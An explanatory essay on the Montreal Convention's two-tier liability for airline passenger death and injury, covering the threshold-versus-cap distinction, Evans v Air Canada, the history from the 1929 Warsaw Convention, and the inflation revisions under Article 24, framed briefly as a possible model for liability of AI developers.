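# The Montreal Convention's two-tier airline liability as a model for AI harm

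## What does the Montreal Convention make an airline pay?

The Montreal Convention is a treaty on what airlines owe when passengers, baggage or cargo come to harm on international flights. States adopted it in Montreal in May 1999, and it entered into force on 4 November 2003, succeeding the Warsaw Convention of 1929. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, keeps the treaty and counted 140 parties to it in October 2024.

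The Convention's best-known rule concerns death and injury. The airline pays a passenger's losses up to a fixed sum whether or not it was at fault. It also pays losses above that sum unless it proves that it was not negligent. Since 28 December 2024 the fixed sum has been 151,880 SDR per passenger, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). That was about US$202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate. An SDR, or Special Drawing Right, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, which the Fund values from a basket of five currencies.

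A legislature could write the same rule for another industry, including the companies that train the most capable AI systems, because nothing in the rule is specific to aircraft. Whether it would suit those companies depends on how it works for airlines, starting with the ideas about fault and proof behind it.

### Fault and proof

Most accident law starts from negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances. Someone who sues for negligence usually has the burden of proof, which means they lose on a point if their evidence doesn't convince the court. Suppose a passenger injures her spine when an aircraft drops in turbulence. To win in negligence, she would have to show, for example, that the pilots ignored a weather warning or switched on the seat-belt sign too late. But the airline has the forecasts, the flight data and the crew's messages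 to the ground, and she starts with none of them.

Strict liability removes that obstacle, because it is a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault. Presumed fault is a milder remedy, under which the defendant is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent. This moves the burden of proof from the injured person to the company. For example, if an aircraft vanishes over an ocean and nobody can establish why, a claimant who has to prove negligence will probably lose. Under presumed fault the airline loses, because it cannot prove that it was careful.

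The Convention applies strict liability to the part of each claim up to the fixed sum (the lower tier) and presumed fault to the part above it (the upper tier). The fixed sum is therefore a threshold between two kinds of liability, not a cap on the total the airline can be made to pay.

### From the accident to the payment

The *Montreal Convention 1999* (1999) applies to international carriage, as determined by the passenger's ticket. The journey must run between two member states, or begin and end in one member state with an agreed stop in another country. Two people in adjacent seats can therefore have different rights if one is on a domestic trip and the other is connecting from abroad.

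Under Article 17(1), the carrier, meaning the airline that sold the journey or the one that operated the flight, is liable for death or injury "upon condition only" that the accident took place on board the aircraft or while the passenger was boarding or leaving it. The claimant must still show that there was an accident, that it caused death or bodily injury, and how large the loss is. A claim can fail on any of these before fault is considered. The treaty does not define "accident", and families still litigate over its meaning. *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reported that on 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a 14-year-old who died of cardiac arrest on an American Airlines flight. His family had wanted the justices to clarify what the word covers.

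Under Article 20, if the carrier proves that the passenger's negligence or other wrongful act caused or contributed to the damage, its liability falls to that extent, possibly to nothing. The reduction also applies when relatives claim for a passenger who has died. It applies in both tiers, so payment is not unconditional even in the lower tier.

Article 21 divides the claim. Up to the threshold, under Article 21(1), the carrier "shall not be able to exclude or limit its liability". Above it, Article 21(2) frees the carrier if it proves either of these things:

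- (a) neither the carrier nor any of its servants or agents brought about the damage through negligence or other wrongdoing;
- (b) the damage resulted "solely" from the negligence or other wrongdoing of a third party.

Because (a) covers the airline's servants and agents, an airline cannot succeed by showing that its management was careful if a pilot was not. In (b), "third party" means an outsider who caused the harm, such as an air traffic control authority. The damage must be due "solely" to the outsider, so if a controller's mistake and a crew's mistake together caused a collision, the airline remains liable for the upper tier. Logically, (b) seems to add little, because damage due solely to an outsider's wrong cannot also be due to the airline's negligence. In practice, it gives the airline another way to make its case, with evidence of what somebody else did. How much evidence of its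 own care an airline needs under (a) is harder to say, and the courts have had to work it out.

A carrier can offer passengers better terms than these, but not worse ones. Under Article 25 it may agree to higher limits on its liability, or to no limits. Any contract term that would relieve it of liability or set a lower limit is void under Article 26, though the rest of the contract stays in force. Under Article 27 it may also waive its defences. An airline could therefore accept strict liability for every injury, however costly, in its conditions of carriage.

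If its national law requires it, a carrier must make advance payments without delay after an accident, before a court has decided the claim, to meet the immediate economic needs of injured passengers or bereaved families (Article 28). An advance is not an admission of liability, and the carrier may deduct it from the damages it pays later. Article 22(6) also encourages early offers. A court may normally add legal costs and interest to the damages, even where this takes the total past the threshold. This permission does not apply if the damages are no more than the carrier offered in writing within six months of the accident, or before the claimant sued, if that was later.

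Article 29 sets out what passengers give up in exchange. Any action for damages, "however founded", must keep to the Convention's conditions and limits, and courts may not award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Passengers can therefore have no remedy when the Convention does not provide one. *65 United Passengers Alleged Antisemitic Abuse*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, describes a suit against United Airlines over an April 2023 flight from Newark to Tel Aviv that turned back. The passengers alleged antisemitic remarks by staff, hours on the ground with little water, and emotional distress. The court held that hunger, thirst and discomfort were not bodily injury, and that the Convention displaced claims under state and federal law even where it provided no remedy. It dismissed the suit without deciding whether the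 allegations were true.

Article 37 of the Convention preserves any right the airline has under national law to recover what it pays from someone else. If a defective part brings down an aircraft whose crew and mechanics did everything properly, the airline must still pay each family up to the threshold, but it can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Strict liability in the lower tier therefore determines who pays passengers and their families, but not who finally bears the cost. Families do not have to work out which of several companies was to blame before they receive anything.

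All of this assumes the airline can pay. Article 50 requires member states to make their carriers hold "adequate insurance" for their liability under the Convention, and a state may require evidence of it from foreign carriers that fly there. The article sets no minimum amount, a notable gap in a regime with no ceiling on what a single passenger can recover. National regulators therefore decide how much insurance backs the upper tier.

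### The rule in figures

If a passenger proves a loss of 90,000 SDR, perhaps from a broken leg and some months without wages, the whole loss is below the threshold. The airline owes the full 90,000 SDR whether or not its crew was careless, so a trial about negligence would waste both sides' money.

If a passenger suffers a permanent spinal injury and proves a loss of 1,000,000 SDR, the airline owes the first 151,880 SDR whether or not it was negligent. It also owes the remaining 848,120 SDR, roughly US$1.13 million at the October 2024 rate, unless it can disprove negligence. In general, the airline owes the full proven loss *L* if its defence fails, and the smaller of *L* and the threshold *T* if its defence succeeds.

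| Proven loss (SDR) | Airline cannot disprove negligence | Airline disproves negligence | Result under a true cap of 151,880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 151,880 | 151,880 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 151,880 | 151,880 |

Article 20 reduces what the airline owes when the passenger was partly to blame. If ignoring the seat-belt sign caused a fifth of the damage, the claim for 90,000 SDR falls to 72,000, and the claim for a million falls to 800,000 if the airline has no other defence. If the airline also disproves negligence, the amount owed on the larger claim depends on which reduction comes first. Taking a fifth off the whole loss first leaves 800,000 SDR, which the defence then cuts to 151,880. Applying the defence first and then taking a fifth off the 151,880 leaves 121,504. Articles 20 and 21 do not clearly set the order.

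Under Article 23, a court converts the SDR figure into its own currency at the rate on the day of judgment, so the threshold's value in dollars or euros changes slightly while a case is pending.

### Why the threshold is not a cap

The last column of the table shows the most common misreading of the Convention, that the threshold is the most an airline has to pay for a death or injury. Official language encourages this misreading. ICAO's news release *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) gave 151,880 SDR as the new "limit for death or bodily injury", in the same list as the limits for delay and lost baggage. The UK Government's *Carriage by Air Acts (Implementation of the Montreal Convention 1999) Order 2002* (2002), which brought the treaty into British law, groups Articles 21 and 22 together as "limitations on liability". Article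 24 of the treaty itself, which provides for regular adjustment for inflation, uses "limits" for the amounts in both articles. A View from the Wing post went further, saying that the Convention "caps damages", perhaps at too low a level, and that a cap gives airlines little reason to behave better.

The figures for delay and baggage are caps. An airline that delays a passenger owes at most 6,303 SDR, and one that loses a suitcase owes at most 1,519 SDR unless the passenger declared a higher value and paid any extra charge. A passenger can ordinarily recover more only by proving that the airline or its staff meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. For injury and death, the burden of proof is on the airline. The passenger with the million-SDR loss can recover more than 151,880 SDR unless the airline proves that it was not at fault. The objection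 about incentives therefore fails, at least in the form View from the Wing gave it, because a careless airline is liable for the whole loss.

The threshold works like a cap only when the airline's defence succeeds, which is probably where the confusion comes from. The standard ticket notice of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, does not describe the threshold as a cap. The version in IATA's *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memorandum to its members, tells passengers that there are "no financial limits in respect of death or bodily injury" and gives 151,880 SDR as the amount up to which the carrier cannot exclude or limit its liability. However, the notice leaves out the airline's defence above that amount, so a passenger could fairly conclude that the airline will pay everything. Two passengers on an Air Canada flight argued much the same from a similar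 sentence in their contract, and took the case to Australia's highest court.

### Evans v Air Canada

On 11 July 2019 Renae Evans and her daughter Stephanie were flying from Vancouver to Sydney when their Boeing 777 hit severe turbulence south-west of Hawaii and dropped suddenly. Renae Evans alleged damage to two discs in her neck that required a disc replacement and a fusion, and her daughter alleged soft-tissue injuries along the spine. Both also alleged psychological injuries. They sued in New South Wales on 28 June 2021, about two weeks before the Convention's two-year limit for claims ran out.

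Air Canada argued that, under Article 21(2), if the damage was not due to its negligence, it owed each woman no more than 113,100 SDR (about A$240,000), the threshold in force on the day of the flight. The passengers replied that the airline had given up this defence by contract. Rule 105(C)(1)(a) of its tariff, the published terms that formed part of their contract, stated that where the Convention applied there were "no financial limits in respect of death or bodily injury".

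The *Appellants' submissions* (2024) argue that Article 21(2) imposes a financial limit, because saying that a carrier is not liable "to the extent that" damages exceed a stated sum is a natural way to set one. Article 25 allows a carrier to agree to "no limits of liability whatsoever". The submissions argue that a tariff promising no financial limits was such an agreement, and that it removed both the limit in Article 21(2) and the defence that depended on it. They also note that the Convention's preamble speaks of protecting consumers, and they criticise the Court of Appeal for never asking what a reasonable person would take the tariff's wording to mean.

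Air Canada's *Respondent's submissions* (2025) argue that the threshold only separates two tiers of unlimited liability. On that view, the sentence in the tariff correctly described the treaty and did not give up any of the airline's rights. The airline also argued more broadly that Article 25 could never apply to Article 21(2), only to true caps such as those for delay and baggage.

The trial judge sided with the passengers, and the New South Wales Court of Appeal sided with the airline. In *Evans v Air Canada*, decided on 14 May 2025, five judges of the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the passengers' appeal. They held that Articles 17 and 21 together create "a continuous regime of unlimited liability". The threshold divides that liability only for what they called the "no negligence" defence, which can defeat only liability above the threshold.

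The passengers did win one point of law. The judges rejected Air Canada's narrow view of Article 25 and held that a carrier may use it to raise the threshold or to give up the Article 21(2) defence entirely. They were unpersuaded by the suggestion that no sensible airline would do so, and quoted the aviation lawyer Bin Cheng, who wrote in 2004 that the difference in cost between insuring passengers for 100,000 SDR each and for full compensation "becomes negligible".

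The passengers lost because the judges did not read this particular tariff as waiving Air Canada's defence. They reasoned that the sentence about financial limits was true whether or not the airline kept its defence, because liability under the Convention is unlimited overall. The surrounding text supported this reading. Canadian regulations required the airline to state its limits of liability in the tariff, and the neighbouring clauses mostly reported what various treaties and regulations provided. Another clause incorporated all of the Convention's liability rules into the contract. The tariff expressly waived a defence under the older Warsaw rules, but rule 105(C)(1)(a) contained no words of waiver. A further clause denied liability for injuries that the airline's negligence had not caused, which would be odd alongside a promise to pay regardless of negligence.

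So the passengers' case depended on treating the threshold as a cap, because a promise of "no financial limits" could lift only a cap. Had they succeeded, other airlines whose contracts repeat IATA's sentence might also have lost their defence. This is an inference from the wording, and each contract would need its own reading, but the difference between a threshold and a cap could affect a lot of money.

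The ruling left open whether Air Canada had been negligent. The parties had asked the courts to decide, before any trial on the facts, whether the women could recover more than the threshold even if the airline proved that it was not negligent. The answer was no, so the airline could still try to prove it was not negligent. The Australian law firm Carter Capner (2025) wrote that the women's compensation was now capped at around A$230,000 unless they could prove that the flight crew had played some role in the event. This is wrong, because the burden of proof is on the airline. If neither side can show why the aircraft was in that air, or whether the crew could have avoided it, Air Canada must compensate the women for all the losses they prove.

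## How did states arrive at two tiers and a threshold of 100,000 SDR?

Since the Warsaw Convention of 1929, airlines have had to prove that they took care. In return, the convention capped each passenger's claim, and disputes over that cap dominated the next seventy years. The United States wanted it raised and later removed, while most other governments and the airlines resisted. The airlines eventually gave up the cap in their own contracts, a few years before a treaty conference removed it.

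### The bargain of 1929

Commercial flights between Paris and London began in 1919, and the French government soon wanted international rules on who should pay when something went wrong on a flight. *The Modernisation of Air Carrier Liability* (Sipos, 2019) traces the drafting of a treaty from a Paris conference in 1925, through a committee of legal experts, to a conference in Warsaw in October 1929. Delegates from 33 countries attended the Warsaw conference, and the United States sent only an observer. The treaty took effect in February 1933, and the United States joined in 1934.

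The drafters borrowed the cap from maritime law. One serious crash could bankrupt an airline, and Sipos explains that capping liability made insurance cheaper and accident costs easier to predict. Passengers who wanted more protection could buy their own insurance, and the ticket had to warn them that the airline's liability was limited.

Article 17 of the Warsaw Convention made the airline liable for much the same accidents as the Montreal Convention does now. Under Article 20(1), the airline was not liable if it proved that it and its agents had taken "all necessary measures" to avoid the damage, or that no such measures were possible. This was presumed fault, and it applied even to the smallest claims. Article 22(1) capped liability at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, about US$8,300 in 1933. Under Article 25, the cap did not apply if the claimant proved that the airline or its agents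 had caused the damage by wilful misconduct. In *Evans*, the High Court of Australia quoted a textbook description of the arrangement as "a quid pro quo", in which airlines got limited liability and passengers got almost certain recovery.

The recovery was small, however. Suppose a passenger died in a crash in 1935 and his widow proved a loss of US$50,000. She received about US$8,300, or nothing if the airline showed that it had taken all necessary measures. To recover the other US$41,700 she had to prove wilful misconduct, which was much harder to prove than negligence. In *Evans*, Air Canada's lawyers cited a 1951 American definition under which the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally, either knowing that injury would probably follow or with reckless disregard of the probable consequences. A pilot who misread an instrument did not meet that definition. *The Time Has Come* (2023), a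 history written from the claimants' side, says airlines usually won these disputes in the American courts, which made the cap "an effective shield".

Claimants therefore looked for other ways round the cap, efforts that Moore, in *The New Montreal Liability Convention, Major Changes in International Air Law*, calls "legal and judicial gymnastics". The Convention removed the cap if an airline carried a passenger without a proper ticket, so American lawyers began to examine the tickets. Sipos describes a case against Alitalia over a crash near Shannon in Ireland, in which the court removed the cap because the airline had printed the warning in type too small to read. A family's compensation could thus depend on type size, regardless of how carefully the crew had flown. Relatives of a passenger killed on Korean Air Lines Flight 007 tried the same argument over a warning in 8-point type, where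 an airline agreement called for 10-point, but the US Supreme Court rejected it in 1989. Relatives of that flight's victims later recovered in full because of the pilots' conduct.

### Strict liability by private agreement

The drafters had fixed the cap in gold so that it would keep its value if currencies fell. This failed once governments left the gold standard. Moore notes that American courts kept converting the francs at an official gold price last set in 1958, while wages and prices rose. The cap hurt American families most, because claimants in the United States pay their own lawyers, usually out of whatever they recover.

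In the early 1950s the US government asked for a higher liability cap. The Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled it to 250,000 francs, or about US$16,600, and left the other terms largely unchanged. The protocol came into force in 1963 without the United States. The State Department explained why in the U.S. Senate's *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000), the file President Clinton sent to senators when he asked them to approve the Montreal Convention. The government had paired the protocol with a bill for compulsory accident insurance, which set payments for each type of injury and built the cost into ticket prices. The bill failed, largely because the payments were too low, and the government withdrew the protocol from the Senate.

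In 1965 the United States gave notice of denunciation, the formal step for leaving a treaty. On 13 May 1966, two days before the notice was to take effect, it withdrew the notice in exchange for a private agreement among the airlines, negotiated through IATA, on terms that other governments had refused. Under this Montreal Intercarrier Agreement, an airline flying to, from or through the United States would pay up to US$75,000 of a passenger's proven losses without using the "all necessary measures" defence. Only the passenger's own negligence could reduce the payment.

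The new cap was nine times the Warsaw cap, but the change in the type of liability mattered more. Airlines had previously been presumed at fault, and now they were strictly liable up to the cap. To recover more than that, claimants still had to prove wilful misconduct.

The agreement relied on Article 22(1) of the Warsaw Convention, which let a carrier and passenger agree to a higher limit "by special contract". Each airline wrote the new terms into its conditions of carriage, so every passenger who bought a ticket accepted them. Moore thinks this was probably illegal, because Article 32 voided contracts that were made before an accident and changed the law to be applied. The objection is weak against the higher limit, which Article 22(1) allowed, but stronger against the waiver of a defence, which the article did not mention. American regulators nevertheless approved the agreement and required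 airlines to adhere to it in order to fly to the United States, and it stayed in place for three decades.

It also divided the system by route. Airlines were strictly liable for up to US$75,000 to a passenger flying from London to New York, while their liability to a passenger flying from London to Nairobi depended on which version of the Warsaw rules the two countries shared.

### The figure of 100,000

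Governments tried to bring everyone back under one treaty at Guatemala City in 1971. The protocol they agreed there would have made airlines strictly liable for up to 1,500,000 gold francs, or US$100,000, per passenger. In return, the cap would have held even for wilful misconduct, which made the protocol harsher on passengers than Warsaw, where such misconduct removed the cap. States that thought the sum too low could have added their own insurance schemes.

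The new sum was exactly twelve times the Warsaw figure, and twelve times US$8,300 is US$99,600. The negotiators seem to have multiplied the old number until it reached a round one in dollars, although the State Department's history neither explains the choice nor contains an estimate of victims' losses to support it.

The protocol never came into force. In 1975 a conference in Montreal, called mainly to deal with cargo, put the protocol's passenger rules into Additional Protocol No. 3. By then gold had become useless as a unit of account, so the delegates replaced francs with SDRs. The State Department told senators that the change of unit was "the only change in content". The International Monetary Fund had originally given one SDR the same gold value as one US dollar, so the 1971 cap, then worth US$100,000, became 100,000 SDR.

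This is where the figure in the Montreal Convention comes from, and in 1975 it was an unbreakable cap.

Protocol No. 3 needed US ratification, which required the Senate's approval. In 1981 the government proposed adding a Supplemental Compensation Plan, an insurance scheme worth US$200,000 on top of the airline's payment, which would have raised the total to about US$300,000. Senators still rejected the protocol, largely because they would not accept any limit on what passengers could recover. A later attempt, with a plan that had no limit, also failed to win enough votes.

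*MC 99 Policy Overview and Benefits* (Opolot, 2026), a presentation for an ICAO workshop, describes the attempts of 1971 and 1975 as unsuccessful. That is right for passengers, but a separate 1975 protocol, No. 4, modernised the rules for cargo and came into force for the United States in March 1999.

From 1974 a group of other countries worked to raise the limits their airlines applied, through what became known as the Malta Agreement. By the 1980s the limit on a passenger's compensation could depend on the route, the airline, and which protocols each country had ratified.

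### The airlines give up the cap

Japan's international airlines were the first to turn 100,000 SDR, which the 1975 delegates had meant as a cap, into a threshold. In the early 1990s they accepted liability for death or injury up to that sum, with contributory negligence as the only defence. Above it they accepted unlimited liability unless they could show that they were not at fault. The airlines put these terms in their ticket conditions some seven years before the Montreal Convention set out the same basic scheme in Article 21.

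IATA wanted something similar for everyone, but competitors who meet to agree contract terms risk breaking antitrust law. In September 1993 it asked the American government for immunity, which officials granted in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order on Discussion Authority Regarding Limits and Conditions of Passenger Liability* (1995). Officials thought a treaty would be best, but it had proved "complex and lengthy". They preferred an agreement among airlines to the other options because letting each airline write its own terms would leave some travellers badly protected, and a rule imposed by Washington on every airline serving the country might provoke enough opposition from trading partners to defeat it. IATA had pointed out that the US$75,000 limit of 1966 would exceed US$300,000 after inflation, and nobody filed an objection to its request.

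When the airlines met in the summer of 1995, they first leaned towards a higher cap of 250,000 SDR, then about US$365,000. A number of them later concluded that dropping the cap would be better. The IATA Intercarrier Agreement on Passenger Liability of 31 October 1995 described the Warsaw limits as "grossly inadequate in most countries", and its signatories agreed to waive them.

A further agreement in May 1996 gave airlines the wording for their tariffs. Air Canada's submissions in *Evans* quote the agreement's main terms. The airline would not invoke the Warsaw cap for any claim for compensatory damages, or use the "all necessary measures" defence for the part of a claim up to 100,000 SDR, but it reserved every other defence. These terms produced strict liability up to 100,000 SDR and presumed fault, without a cap, above it. An airline that signed only the 1995 agreement gave up the cap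 but could still defend the whole claim by proving that it had taken all necessary measures.

In February 1997, the US Department of Transportation approved the IATA agreements and an agreement among American carriers that also allowed compensation to be determined under the law of the passenger's home country, where the applicable law permitted it. By the spring of 1999, FlightGlobal reported, 122 airlines had signed the 1995 agreement. A year later, the State Department gave the same count and said that the signatories represented more than 90 per cent of the world's air transport industry and that most had also signed the agreement on the first 100,000 SDR.

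The airlines had several reasons to waive the cap. American officials had shown in 1965 that they would leave the treaty system over it, and in 1995 they were openly considering rules of their own. A waiver avoided expensive litigation over whether a crew's conduct amounted to wilful misconduct. The waiver also undercut the original argument for the cap, that airlines could not survive without it. Sipos defends that argument by pointing to how little airlines earn, on average US$2.56 per passenger for a one-way flight in 2012. But by then most of the industry had carried uncapped liability for about fifteen years, and removing the cap had not put the airlines out of business.

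In October 1997, the European Community adopted Council Regulation 2027/97, which required Community airlines to accept terms much like those in the IATA agreements. An airline could no longer keep the old cap by declining to sign. Community airlines were now under a legal duty, while many foreign competitors were bound only by their own contracts. When the European Commission (2000) proposed bringing Community law into line with the new Montreal treaty, it wanted the same rules to apply to Community carriers and those of other countries.

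### Three weeks in Montreal

ICAO had been working towards a new treaty since December 1994, when its Council asked for an analysis of the limits as part of an effort to modernise the Warsaw system. Its Legal Committee took up a draft in 1997. According to a textbook quoted by the High Court of Australia, "all attention was focused only on" the IATA agreements by then, and the draft embodied them. The states therefore began negotiating from the airlines' contracts.

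Delegates from 117 countries met in Montreal from 10 to 28 May 1999. Their draft made an airline liable up to a threshold and imposed unlimited liability above it, subject to defences. It also exempted airlines from liability for death or injury that resulted from the passenger's own state of health, but the final text omits this exemption.

The High Court of Australia, working from the conference minutes, described a split over the draft. The draft's strongest supporters pointed out that it resembled the regime the airlines already had, and warned that rejecting it would continue the fragmentation the conference was supposed to end. Other delegations feared that unlimited liability would raise insurance premiums, hurt state-owned carriers and threaten civil aviation in developing countries.

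The fear was reasonable in principle, because damages depend heavily on where the passenger lived and which court hears the case. A small airline from a poor country could face claims on one flight far larger than its usual ones. Its insurer would charge for that risk, and its other passengers would pay the premium through their fares. The airlines that had led the move to waive the cap were mostly better able to spread such a cost. Each airline that joined the 1996 agreement had also chosen to accept the cost, whereas a treaty would bind every carrier of a member state.

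Pakistan, Vietnam and India each put forward an alternative text, as did a group of 53 African states and the Arab countries that belonged to a joint civil aviation commission. None won significant support from other delegations. But the conference chairman noticed that the African states, India and Vietnam had all accepted the principle of unlimited liability in their proposals. So the disagreement was only about the circumstances in which an airline's liability became unlimited and who would have to prove them.

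In the second week the chairman took the question to a smaller negotiating group, the Friends of the Chairman. He reported that the overwhelming majority of delegates now accepted strict liability up to some threshold and believed that liability should sometimes be unlimited. He then offered two drafts, one with two tiers and one with three. Under both, an airline's liability became unlimited, on certain conditions, once a claim passed a particular sum. The American delegate strongly disliked both drafts.

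The group settled on two tiers. The chairman told the full conference that two tiers would preserve the "continued predictability of recovery" below the threshold, where he expected most cases to fall. Most international passengers already had this predictability under their tickets. A third tier would have added another boundary for lawyers to dispute.

He also reported the group's conclusion that the burden of proof should be on the airline where liability was unlimited. The judgment quotes this conclusion without any argument for it, but the history largely explains it. Airlines had carried the burden under Warsaw since 1929, and in the 1996 agreement they had kept only a defence that they had to prove. A treaty that required passengers to prove negligence above 100,000 SDR would have given many of them less than the contracts it was meant to replace. The United States, which had wanted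 the cap gone for decades, would have had little reason to sign such a treaty.

The delegates changed what the airline had to prove. Under Warsaw, it had to show that it had taken "all necessary measures". Under Article 21 of the new treaty, it only had to disprove negligence or other wrongdoing, which on its face is less demanding.

At the close of the conference, its president summed up the outcome as strict liability up to 100,000 SDR and "unlimited liability thereafter, but with the burden of proof on the carrier". Fifty-two states, including the United States, signed immediately. The State Department told the Senate that the treaty met every key American objective.

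Moore draws a more critical conclusion from much the same facts. In his view, the treaty extended the American system of liability to the world and ended Warsaw's main benefit, a definite sum that every passenger could know in advance. He points out that two victims of the same crash might now receive very different awards because they lived in different countries. But the Warsaw sum was definite only as a maximum, since an airline owed nothing if it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. The airlines themselves had already given up the uniform cap by 1999, and the treaty made that change general. Its lower tier also gave every passenger the certainty that Moore values.

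### A number nobody recalculated

Most of the instruments between 1929 and 1999 are easier to compare by asking what the sum did in each of them.

| Year | Instrument | Sum per passenger | Liability up to the sum | Liability above the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Warsaw Convention | 125,000 francs (US$8,300) | Presumed fault | Only for wilful misconduct, proved by the claimant |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | 250,000 francs (US$16,600) | Presumed fault | Only for intentional or reckless harm, proved by the claimant |
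| 1966 | Airlines' agreement for US routes | US$75,000 | Strict | Only for wilful misconduct, proved by the claimant |
| 1971 | Guatemala City Protocol (never in force) | 1,500,000 francs (US$100,000) | Strict | None |
| 1975 | Additional Protocol No. 3 (never in force) | 100,000 SDR | Strict | None |
| Early 1990s | Japanese airlines' waiver | 100,000 SDR | Strict | Presumed fault, no cap |
| 1996 | IATA implementing agreement | 100,000 SDR | Strict | Presumed fault, no cap |
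| 1999 | Montreal Convention | 100,000 SDR | Strict | Presumed fault, no cap |

The figure stayed at 100,000 SDR from 1975 to 1999, while the rule for damages above it changed from no liability to unlimited liability. The delegates of 1999 probably did not set the threshold by estimating families' losses from death and injury, because it exactly matches a cap that an earlier conference had converted from gold francs. The High Court of Australia also traced the figure to earlier agreements in *Evans*, where it held that the sum in the airlines' agreements of 1995 and 1996 became the threshold in Article 21(2).

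ICAO studied the limits before the conference and, as the court described it, found widespread dissatisfaction with the Warsaw sums. That was a reason to replace the old figures, but it did not supply a new one. In the court's account of the minutes, delegates argued about insurance, tiers and proof, and no one derived 100,000 SDR from victims' losses. This account would be weak evidence by itself, because the judges were interpreting Article 21 and had no need to report every exchange about money. The fact that the figure stayed unchanged is much stronger evidence that it was not derived from losses.

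The dollar values support the same conclusion. In 2000 the State Department valued 100,000 SDR at about US$135,000. IATA calculated that the US$75,000 airlines had accepted in 1966 would have been worth more than US$300,000 by the mid-1990s. In real terms, the strict liability in the treaty was therefore worth less than half of what passengers on American routes had been promised thirty-three years earlier. A fresh calculation based on the losses of American families would have produced a much larger sum.

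The old figure could still be workable. Many injuries on aircraft are minor, and courts in many countries award modest damages even for a death, so the chairman may have been right that most claims would fall below the threshold. Setting it too low was also a smaller mistake than it had been under Warsaw, because liability above it was no longer capped.

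## How is the threshold revised, and has it kept its value?

The delegates of 1999 took the 100,000 SDR threshold from older agreements but added a way to update it. Under Warsaw, raising the cap required a new diplomatic conference and ratification state by state, and the Hague Protocol of 1955 produced the only real increase for passengers that came into force this way. The Montreal Convention instead links the threshold to consumer prices, and an increase takes effect unless most member states object.

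### The procedure in Article 24

The British Foreign Office published the official treaty text in FCDO (2004). Article 24 gives the task of revision to ICAO, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Every five years ICAO works out an inflation factor, which is the rise in prices since the previous revision. It averages the consumer price indices of the states whose currencies make up the SDR, giving more weight to the currencies that count for more in it.
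2. If the factor is above 10 per cent, ICAO must notify the member states of new, higher sums. If not, the old sums stay.
3. Member states have three months to register disapproval. If a majority does so, the increase does not take effect and the matter goes to a meeting of the member states.
4. Otherwise the new sums take effect six months after the notice.

A third of the member states can also ask for a revision at any time if inflation since the last one exceeds 30 per cent. George Leloudas, a professor of air law at Swansea University, noted in IISTL's *The new liability limits of the Montreal Convention 1999 take effect* (2019) that states had never used this option. They could not have used it in the next few years either, because the inflation factor from 2018 to 2023 was only 17.9 per cent, even with the price rises after the pandemic.

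ICAO set out that calculation in a letter of June 2024, which IATA passed on to its members. In 2022 consumer prices rose by 8.0 per cent in the United States, 8.4 per cent in the euro area, 9.1 per cent in Britain, 2.5 per cent in Japan and 2.0 per cent in China. ICAO weighted these rates by each currency's share of the SDR, which was 43 per cent for the dollar, 29 for the euro, 12 for the yuan, 8 for the yen and 7 for the pound, and got an average of about 7 per cent. It did the same for each year from 2019 to 2023 and compounded the results, which raised the index from 100 in 2018 to 117.9 in 2023.

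ICAO has no discretion over the size of an increase, and objectors have little power to stop one. In 2009, 14 of the Convention's 92 parties disapproved of the first revision, according to ICAO's *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2009). The increase still bound all 92. ICAO's *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024) reported that no majority had objected to that year's revision.

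The European Union is a party to the Convention alongside its member states, and decides on their behalf in this area. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) found no reason to object, because the review was technical and followed a fixed method. It also noted that Article 53 leaves regional organisations out when counting a majority, so it is unclear whether an EU objection would count. The Commission avoided the problem by addressing its decision to the member states too, and requiring them not to object. If the EU wanted to block an increase, this question would have to be settled.

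### Four reviews, three increases

ICAO has completed four reviews. The last column of the table shows how much US prices rose over the same years, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U).

| Review | Years of inflation counted | ICAO's factor | Threshold (SDR) | Rise in US CPI-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2003–2008 | 13.1% | 113,100 from 30 December 2009 | 17.0% |
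| 2014 | From 2008 | Below 10% | No change | 8.2% to 2013 |
| 2019 | 2008–2018 | 13.9% | 128,821 from 28 December 2019 | 16.6% |
| 2024 | 2018–2023 | 17.9% | 151,880 from 28 December 2024 | 21.3% |

Each increase applies to the previous figure: 100,000 × 1.131 is 113,100, then 113,100 × 1.139 is 128,821, and 128,821 × 1.179 is 151,880, rounded to the nearest whole SDR.

In 2014 the Canadian law firm AHBL reported in *Status Quo for Limits of Liability under Montreal Convention* that inflation had not reached the trigger, so the sums would not change for another five years. Article 24 measures inflation from the last revision, not the last review, so the inflation of those years counted towards the 13.9 per cent revision of 2019. But the threshold did not change for ten years, and passengers injured in the meantime got no benefit from the later increase.

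The next review is due in 2029. ICAO sent its notices for all three increases at the end of June, so a new figure would probably take effect in late December 2029. An increase is uncertain because inflation of 2 per cent a year, the usual target of central banks, comes to 10.4 per cent over five years, only just above the 10 per cent trigger. A few years of very low inflation in China or Japan could hold the inflation factor below the trigger, and the threshold might then stay at 151,880 SDR until 2034.

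### Which figure applies to which passenger

A revision helps only passengers whose accidents happen after it takes effect. Clyde & Co's *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024), a note by an aviation law firm, explains that the time of carriage governs a claim, and Leloudas gave the same rule for the 2019 increase. The threshold in *Evans* was 113,100 SDR because the flight took place five months before that increase. Courts convert the threshold into national currency at the exchange rate on the date of judgment.

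A passenger injured on 27 December 2024 came under a threshold that reflected 2018 prices. For the same injury a day later, the threshold was 23,059 SDR (about US$30,700) higher.

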